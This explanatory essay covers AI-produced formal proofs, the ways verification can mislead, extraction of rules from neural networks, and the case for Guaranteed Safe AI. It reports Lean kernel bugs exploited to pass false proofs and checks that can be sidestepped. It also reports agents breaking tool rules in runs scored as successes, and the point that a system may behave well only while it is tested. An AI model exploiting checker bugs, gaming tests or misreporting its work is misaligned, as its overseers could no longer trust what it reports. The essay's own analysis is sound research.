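In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In the same month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates that proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof.

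OpenAI was not alone. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a short explanatory note, not as a conventional paper. The sizes below come from the same work and from de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*:

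| Lean code | Lines |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force | about 230,000 |
| Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics | 2.5 million |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | over 13 million |
| Alpöge, Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million |

Even running the check can be difficult for a proof this large. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who blogs about Lean, to look at its Fermat proof. He writes in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory, and that he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

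### What people had to judge about Yang–Mills

OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. The committee withheld the proof during its work, which annoyed many mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the proof online on 10 November with a piece still missing.

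A computer had already settled whether the proof was valid. According to the committee's statement of 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. To answer it, according to the statement of 3 November, the committee compared the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the formal proof with the informal account.

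The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that a particular theory exists must list enough of that theory's properties, or a different theory may satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The result stands, but it took specialists to find that the original formal statement hadn't fully supported it.

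Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A kernel could not have detected this, because a proof term does not record who had the ideas. A similar dispute had followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned unpublished research by outside mathematicians and raised the question of whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished discoveries.

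### Wrong statements

Buzzard gives an example of a wrong formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Someone translating this into Lean might write "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the formal statement is false.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would expose the error. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse. If the translator required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

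The same asymmetry affects much bigger theorems. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, since a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries, since the theorem would still be true with them.

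Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, chosen from about 4,000 attempted problems, and around 45% came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that including Lean code meant a paper's main theorem had been checked. Lean still seems to have been useful, since the three papers that OpenAI had to retract because of a sign error had no Lean code.

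Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the proof in the accompanying paper, so the kernel's approval gives no assurance about the written argument. This mismatch doesn't make the formal theorem wrong, but it matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for every text, but an expert can still check a particular statement, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

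De Moura said at a symposium that humans would continue to check whether the statements and definitions capture a paper's intent (The Stanford Daily, *‘Like space aliens landing’*).

### Hidden axioms

A Lean file can also contain axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. Much of Mathlib relies on three standard axioms. But an author can add "the Riemann hypothesis is true" as an axiom and then prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line. Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, `sorry`, also lets a statement through without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on `sorry`, so these gaps are easy to detect if somebody runs it.

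A tool called Comparator, available through Lean's package index Reservoir, automates the comparison. The user supplies one file with the trusted statement and another with the untrusted proof, plus a list of permitted axioms. According to the description on Ecosyste.ms, the tool then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, so that malicious code can do little damage, and exports the results.
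2. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

Honest authors can also misreport what a proof assistant has checked. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the other files depended on a standard axiom that the pages hadn't listed.

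### Kernel bugs

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about a simple number procedure. An AI had helped to produce it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to how Lean's kernel handles data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list. The kernel converts these into a simpler form, and in rare cases the conversion dropped a part before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could hide a nonsensical expression in that part and prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

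Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the bug was reported. But the false proof had also passed an outdated copy of nanoda, a second kernel that a different programmer wrote in a different language. The proof exploited both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers acknowledged in their release notice that Comparator would not have helped (Lean, 2026).

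In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design. He thinks that a kernel should contain very few principles and that everything else, including complicated data types, should be built from them outside it. That takes much more work, but an error in a construction outside the kernel can't lead to a contradiction. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

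De Moura partly answered this in an account published two days later. A cybersecurity AI from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that somebody was relying on, but nanoda's catching them shows that a second kernel adds protection.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so Breitner also made a Rust version, with a proof that it follows the same method.

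*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check the Riemann proof when it appeared. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but AI has made such bugs much easier to find. The security company Trail of Bits found another one while using GPT-5.6 to review code. This bug was outside the kernel, in code that handles text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows how it caused Lean to display check marks next to a meaningless proof.

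### A program with its specification

Dafny, the language in which Soteria proves an agent's plans, does for programs what Lean does for theorems, but with more automation. This method finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures  forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
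    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that no element is larger than the result m. The loop goes through the list one element at a time, and its invariants are facts that hold before and after every pass. The important one is that m is at least as large as each of the first k elements.

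Dafny has to prove that the invariants are true at the start, when k is 1 and m is the first element, and that each pass keeps them true. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the second invariant becomes the postcondition. An SMT solver does these proofs automatically, and the programmer supplies only the specification and the invariants. But users have to trust the solver and Dafny's translation into logic, which together are much larger than Lean's kernel.

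The specification above is incomplete because it doesn't require m to be one of the elements. If somebody adds `m := m + 1` after the loop, the method returns a number that is too large, but Dafny still accepts it because no element is larger than the result. The omission is easy to miss even in a two-line specification.

### seL4 and HACMS

People proved large programs correct long before language models could help. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which parts of memory. In 2009 its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code behaves as specified. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, and the project took around 20 person-years.

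DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested whether such work could stop real attackers. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Engineers used seL4 to keep the helicopter's critical software separate from the rest. They then gave a team of professional hackers six weeks and access to the part of the computer that ran the camera, and the hackers could not reach the flight controls from there. This doesn't prove that other attackers would fail, but the hackers started with more access than a real enemy would normally have. The engineers didn't have to verify all the software, because the verified microkernel contained the damage that the unverified parts could do.

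Few companies could afford to have experts write 23 lines of proof for each line of code. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gives this human effort as the reason formal verification is still rare in commercial software. AI might make it more common by reducing that effort.

### How well AI writes verified code

DafnyBench, from 2024, took 782 working Dafny programs, removed the invariants and other hints, and had language models put them back. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on about 68% of the programs, and a year later newer models succeeded on about 96%.

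Its successor, the vericoding benchmark of 2025, is harder because the model receives only a specification and has to write the program as well. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny but only 27% in Lean, probably largely because Dafny's solver finds most of the proof automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to write it.

Yao ran newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. The original benchmark let a model revise its answer a few times after seeing Lean's error messages. Yao instead used the model as an agent that could search Mathlib for useful theorems and test partial proofs. With up to 50 model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks. The earlier Lean figure covers a different set of tasks, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for the change in tasks to explain.

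He also tried having one agent direct several others. In one version, the directing agent chose which unfinished proof to continue. In the other, it chose which assistant should continue, and each assistant kept a full memory of what it had tried. The second version solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks than a single agent and used fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption was still better on the hardest tasks.

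Benchmarks like these are now a poor measure of the best models' limits. They mostly cover short functions and come with the specifications already written. A company that wanted a verified payment system would first have to specify what the system should do, and writing the specification was a large part of the work on seL4. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks based on modern code.

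### Bugs that a proof doesn't cover

An article that bumbledraven (2026) posted to the forum Hacker News describes a search for bugs in a data-compression library that AI had written and proved in Lean. The search found no errors in the proved code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. Two bugs would be a very good result for most software, but an attacker needs only one and will look for it in whatever the proof doesn't cover.

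The seL4 proofs also assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secret data by measuring how long common processors take to perform certain operations. A proof about a program's results doesn't rule out such attacks, because it doesn't model the processor's timing.

A proof also provides no evidence about the aims of the model that wrote it. A malicious model could write a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It could also write a program that sorts every list correctly but takes a week on one of them, which a specification covering only the result would allow. A proof assistant protects people from a malicious author only in the ways their specification covers.

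### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a famous attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in other work, which would probably have exposed any mistake. The existence of a formal proof isn't what convinces them. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and boring that nobody would read or discuss them, so a computer's announcement that a program was "verified" would deserve little confidence. They added that the specification of a real program might be as long and confusing as the program.

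The first part of the argument is less convincing now than when it was made. Nobody has read 17 million lines of Lean, and the seL4 proof was useful to people who never read it. A good kernel checks whether each step follows from the last more reliably than human readers do. Some mathematicians have turned to proof assistants because the social process had failed them. According to Computational Complexity, Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself about one of his own theorems.

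But people still have to carry out the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. They now argue about what a theorem states instead of the steps of its proof, as the Yang–Mills committee did, and they examine the checkers in public. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's Collatz proof to a short contradiction within three days of its release, and 36 competing checkers now take part in a public comparison. This scrutiny works best for famous theorems and widely used tools. Few people will read the specification of an ordinary company's billing software, so the 1979 objection still applies there.

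They were also right that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. A contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) observes that machine-generated proofs can pass every check and still lack the insight people gain by working a proof out themselves. This hardly matters for a flight controller, since passengers only need the software to work, but it matters a great deal for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians hope a proof will teach them why it is true.

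## Explaining networks by converting them into rules, programs and automata

A proof can establish that a system meets its specification without helping anyone understand how it works. People sometimes need to understand this, for example to learn why a network refused a loan or whether it relies on something it shouldn't. MYCIN could show the rules behind its advice. A trained network contains no such rules, so researchers try to build a set of rules that behaves like the network. They usually measure success by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same output. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful set of rules repeats the network's mistakes.

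### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the patient over 60?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Programs can build trees directly from data, but each question splits the data further, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few examples.

TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm, avoids this by using the network to label as many new examples as it needs. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the procedure:

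1. The network labels all the training examples.
2. TREPAN picks the end point of the tree where another question could raise fidelity most. It multiplies the share of cases that reach each end point by the share of those that the tree gets wrong about the network. An end point with 5% of the cases and 50% fidelity (0.025) therefore comes before one with 20% of the cases and 90% fidelity (0.02).
3. It invents further cases that fit all the answers leading to that point, until it has at least 1,000, and the network labels them.
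4. It adds the question that best separates the labels. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. It stops when every end point has almost entirely one label, or when the tree has 15 questions.

They tested it on four data sets, with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the data alone, for comparison:

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
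|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were also small. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's had 10 questions on average and C4.5's had 155.

Even when fidelity looks this high, a tree can be a poor guide to where the network goes wrong. On the promoter data, the network was wrong in 9.4% of cases and the tree in 12.4%, and the two disagreed in 14.3%. Since there are only two possible answers, the tree must have repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes.

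### Trees that control something

Copying a controller is harder than copying a classifier, because one wrong move by the copy can lead to situations that the network never gets into. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to copy a network. VIPER runs the tree as the controller and records the situations it reaches. It then labels each situation with the move the network would have made and trains a new tree on everything collected so far. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

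VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would lose more reward. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's estimate of future reward in situation s minus its estimate after the worst available move. In Atari Pong, this is close to zero while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and end points) to play Pong perfectly, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

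Bastani and colleagues used trees mainly because solvers can handle them easily. They trained a network on a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle, and VIPER converted the network into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then gave a solver the tree and the laws of motion, and it found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. They added one question to the top of the tree to correct the bad move, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

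The original network did not fail in that situation, so the conversion introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to keep the original network in use. They converted networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones into decision trees with 97.9% fidelity, and used a probabilistic model checker to estimate the risk of a collision at 0.3%. They then ran the original networks many times and found that the results differed from the estimates by less than 0.6 percentage points. This statistical test is good evidence about ordinary flights, but it is not a proof. At 97.9% fidelity, the tree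 and the network still choose different actions about four times per drone in a flight of 200 steps, and one of those differences might cause a collision.

Training a tree from the start avoids the problem, since there is no network for it to differ from. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses the verifier's counterexamples as starting points for more training. On a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, this turned unsafe trees into provably successful ones in 53 of 60 runs. In cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, it raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The goal was 200 steps, and Bastani and colleagues had proved only ten.

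König and colleagues also found that test scores are a poor indicator of safety. They could not prove any of the cart-pole trees with nearly perfect scores safe for all 200 steps, and for one tree the proof reached only step 27. Their verifier overestimates the set of states the cart can reach, so that tree may stay safe for longer.

Trees that are easy for a solver to handle can still be too large to be useful as explanations. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 questions per drone. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because its deeper trees are too large for a person to work through by hand.

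### Finite automata

Trees suit networks that take a fixed list of inputs. For networks that read sequences, the natural symbolic counterpart is a finite automaton, which reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s. It starts in "even", switches state at every 1, and accepts the string if it ends in "even".

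Recurrent networks, the standard design for language before transformers, also update an internal state after each symbol, but their state is a long list of numbers. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm from 1987, to extract automata from these networks. L* learns an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is acceptable, which can be checked by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is right and, if not, on which string it fails.

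L*'s second question is whether its proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the network. No one can answer this exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it. They group the network's internal states into a few regions, which gives a second, crude automaton, and look for a string on which the two automata disagree. They then run the network on that string to see which automaton is wrong. If it is the proposed one, L* gets a counterexample. If it is the crude one, they divide a region and continue.

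The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven small languages in a standard set, taking under two seconds for each. For random languages that need ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on more than 99% of test strings.

The method's most useful results came from networks it could not convert. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds, the last complete automaton it had produced had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing. Random sampling for the same length of time found no errors in the network. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

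Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) applies a similar approach to transformers that classify strings from formal languages, which are far simpler than English. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) covers the kind of transformer that generates text, but only with a single layer. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each move between states. It multiplies the numbers along each path that fits a string and adds the products, so it can represent probabilities.

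The construction starts with a table that has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of the same r basic rows, a weighted automaton with r states reproduces the table exactly. If this holds only approximately, the paper bounds the error. But the table for a real language model is too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to three tokens, it has more than 10^14 rows and as many columns. The method has not been run on a real transformer, so its fidelity has not been measured.

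An automaton can instead describe a language-model agent's behavior from the outside. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of recorded agent runs into a small set of event types and trains a recurrent network to predict from these events whether a run will fail. It also uses the events to build an automaton in which each state has a risk of failure. The automata averaged between 5.0 and 32.3 states, depending on the setting, and kept 90.9% of the recurrent network's score for ranking dangerous moments above safe ones.

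They then checked the automaton for a set of customer-service tasks against five rules about using tools. Of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, 21 broke a rule. An automaton of this kind can show where two runs of an agent diverged, but not why the language model chose differently, because the method doesn't use the model's internals.

### Programs and logic rules

MIPS, a 2024 method from Max Tegmark's group at MIT, turns a small recurrent network into a Python program a few lines long. It relies on networks trained on tasks with exact rules often using only a few distinct internal states. To add two binary numbers digit by digit, a network needs to store only whether there is a 1 to carry. MIPS looks for these states, replaces them with whole numbers, writes down a table of how they change, and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

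MIPS solved 32 of 62 test tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs from examples of the task, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Today's language models would presumably do much better than GPT-4, but MIPS would still be useful when a network has learned the wrong thing, because it recovers the program the network learned instead of writing a new one for the task.

Nothing comparable exists for large models. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has shifted towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

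Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, learns logic programs from examples. Given background facts B and a set of positive and negative examples, the learner searches for rules H that, together with B, imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. Suppose a network flags some prescriptions as unsafe. If the background facts list each patient's allergies and the substances in each drug, the learner could use a handful of flagged and unflagged prescriptions to learn the earlier Prolog rule that a drug is unsafe for a patient who is allergic to some substance S in it.

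A decision tree can't express this rule in general form because it would need separate tests for penicillin, aspirin and every other substance. The rule's variable S covers them all, including substances that never appeared in the examples. A researcher would measure the rule's fidelity by comparing its outputs with the network's on new prescriptions.

The search can only use relations that somebody has supplied. If the network flags prescriptions by the hospital ward they come from, and the background facts don't mention wards, the learner will find a poor rule or none. Images are harder, because nobody supplies facts about what is in them. A system called NeSyFOLD records whether each filter in an image network is on or off, and learns rules from those facts. The rules refer to items such as "filter 47", which somebody has to interpret.

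### Exact explanations of single decisions

People often want an explanation of one decision rather than of a whole network. A solver can find a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature destroys the guarantee.

Take a classifier with four inputs that computes f = (a and b) or c, and a case where a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1. The output is 1. The procedure starts with all four values fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, the solver looks for values of the free inputs that would change the output:

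| Input to free | Values still fixed | Can the output become 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b = 1, c = 0, d = 1 | Yes, if a = 0 | Keep a fixed |
| b | a = 1, c = 0, d = 1 | Yes, if b = 0 | Keep b fixed |
| c | a = 1, b = 1, d = 1 | No | Free c |
| d | a = 1, b = 1 | No | Free d |

The explanation is {a, b}. The input d is irrelevant because it doesn't appear in the formula. The value of c matters in other cases, but not in this one.

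A case can have several minimal explanations. If c were also 1, both {a, b} and {c} would guarantee the output. Freeing inputs one at a time finds one of these explanations, and the order determines which one. Finding the smallest takes further search.

Even a decision tree can benefit from this. A tree for f might test c, then a, then b. The path for this case is "c is 0, a is 1, b is 1", which suggests that c contributed to the decision. The path is therefore not always the best explanation, though finding a minimal explanation for a tree is quick.

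Most explanation tools in use don't give guarantees of this kind. SHAP, one of the most popular, scores each feature by how much fixing it changes the expected output, averaged over every possible order of fixing the features. If every input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output of f before anything is fixed is 5/8. Fixing c at 0 first lowers it to 1/4. Averaging over all orders gives a and b a score of 7/24 each, c a score of −5/24 and d a score of 0.

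So c gets a substantial score although its value is not needed to guarantee the decision. The mismatch is worse for the formula (a and b and e) or c. When a, b and e are all 1 and c is again 0, a, b and e each score 15/64 and c scores −17/64. The score for c is then the largest in absolute terms, although c is the only input whose value is not needed to guarantee the decision.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva used small logical functions of this kind in 2023 to argue that even exactly computed SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter. Their criticism is right if users take a high score to mean that the decision depended on the feature. But SHAP measures a feature's average effect, and on average an output of 1 is less likely when c is 0. Someone who wants to know which inputs counted for and against a decision might reasonably want that information.

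Exact explanations of networks take a lot of computation. Each attempt to free a feature requires solving a verification problem, so explaining a 784-pixel image can require solving 784 of them. These problems are unusually hard because freed features can take any value, and verifiers work best when inputs change only slightly. In 2019 Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva reported exact explanations for networks with a single hidden layer of about 20 units. VeriX, a 2023 method for image classifiers, makes the problem easier by letting the freed pixels change only by a limited amount, which gives a weaker guarantee.

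The guarantee may also be stronger than users want. If half the pixels of a handwritten 3 could take any value, they could be set to turn it into an 8, so the explanation has to fix many pixels. The solver also checks combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a pregnant five-year-old, and may include a feature in the explanation only because of them.

### Symbols without meaning

All these methods assume that people can understand symbols better than weights. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes this. One of his examples is a small diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both make the pavement wet. It looks easy to understand, but the labels do most of the work. The mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", and then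 nobody could tell what the diagram was about. The rule about unsafe drugs loses its meaning in the same way when p7, p3 and p9 replace "unsafe", "allergic" and "contains":

```
p7(X, Y) :- p3(X, Z), p9(Y, Z).
```

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Checking that a node labelled "tree" responds to trees is as hard as checking the same thing for a unit in a neural network. He suggests the label makes the problem worse, because people who see it think they already know what the node means.

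One commenter agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong, because size matters. If one model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parts and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is easy to understand. Another reply was that structure helps even without names. The renamed rule still shows that p7 depends only on p3 and p9, whereas in a typical network almost everything can affect everything. Others pointed to large programs that people wrote and can still maintain, such as game engines. However, people chose the names and structure of those programs as they built them, and a program learned from data might not have either.

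The objection applies to some conversions much more than to others. TREPAN's questions are about measured quantities such as a patient's age, whose meaning doesn't depend on the network. The same is true of the ball's position in Pong, and a solver's proof needs only the inputs and outputs to have a clear meaning. But NeSyFOLD's filters are the kind of symbol Wentworth describes, and so are the event types in PrefixGuard. Quite different actions may share a type, so Huang and colleagues can interpret the types only by going back to the recorded steps.

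Zachary Lipton had raised a related doubt in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where he questions the common claim that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He also points out that many researchers call a method interpretable without defining the term.

### Whether rules help people

In experiments, learned rules have helped people in some cases and hindered them in others. Muggleton and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who could not work out a family relation from examples could apply it correctly once they saw the rule that a logic learner had found. A later study from the same group, using simple board games, found that learned rules helped people play better only if the rules were short enough and saved them mental work. People given rules that did not meet both conditions played worse than people who had practised without help.

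Understanding a system is also different from knowing when to distrust it. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) had people judge a program's advice on insulin doses for diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved their understanding of the program but not their decisions, and made them more likely to follow the advice when it was wrong.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found something similar with models that estimate apartment prices. People could predict the output of a simple, fully visible model better than the output of a hidden one. But seeing how a model worked made them less likely to notice and correct its large errors, apparently because there was too much to take in. The models were linear formulas rather than rules, but the result is a warning for anyone who plans to make AI safe by showing its reasoning to a human supervisor.

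### From a specification to weights

The reverse conversion starts with rules and produces a network. In the early 1990s, researchers were turning rules into a network's starting weights and then training the network further. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert a plain-English description into a network, with no training. The language model writes a short Python program that sets every weight.

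Such networks are unusually easy to verify because their weights are mostly small whole numbers or simple fractions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 12 of 15 networks are exactly correct for every input in a stated range. The proof for one network, which checks the last digit of a card number, covers all 10^16 possible numbers. The proofs also avoid the rounding problem that makes many verifiers unreliable. Standard 32-bit arithmetic represents whole numbers up to 2^24 exactly, so if no sum inside the network can exceed that limit, no rounding occurs and the order of the additions doesn't matter. This guarantee doesn't hold on chips that use shorter number formats.

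The checking was necessary. In a network that computes the day of the week, the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer wrong by a day. Another network, which finds shortest paths, is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for anything longer, without warning. The proof identified this limit before anyone ran the network on a longer path.

In a further test, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications with randomly generated details, such as invented calendars and check-digit schemes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 25 of its first attempts were exact. The other five computed income tax and were within 11 cents of the right amount for every whole-dollar income.

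All of these tasks can be specified completely, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a standalone rule. They see uses for such networks where the hardware accepts only networks or where a model has to combine exact and learned parts. Researchers could also use these networks to test the extraction methods, because they know the algorithm inside each network in advance and could check whether a method recovers it.

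## The proposal to rest AI safety on proofs about the world

Bhattacharjee and colleagues could prove their networks exact because arithmetic completely defines tasks such as checking a card number. Harm has no such definition, and it happens outside the program, to patients, passengers or people who depend on a power line. Guaranteed Safe AI proposes extending formal proof to an AI's effects on the world. Before anyone acted on an AI's output, a program would have to prove that the consequences were acceptable, or at least that the risk was below an agreed limit.

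*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal. The paper has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a serious fault and a system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. ChatGPT was tested for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

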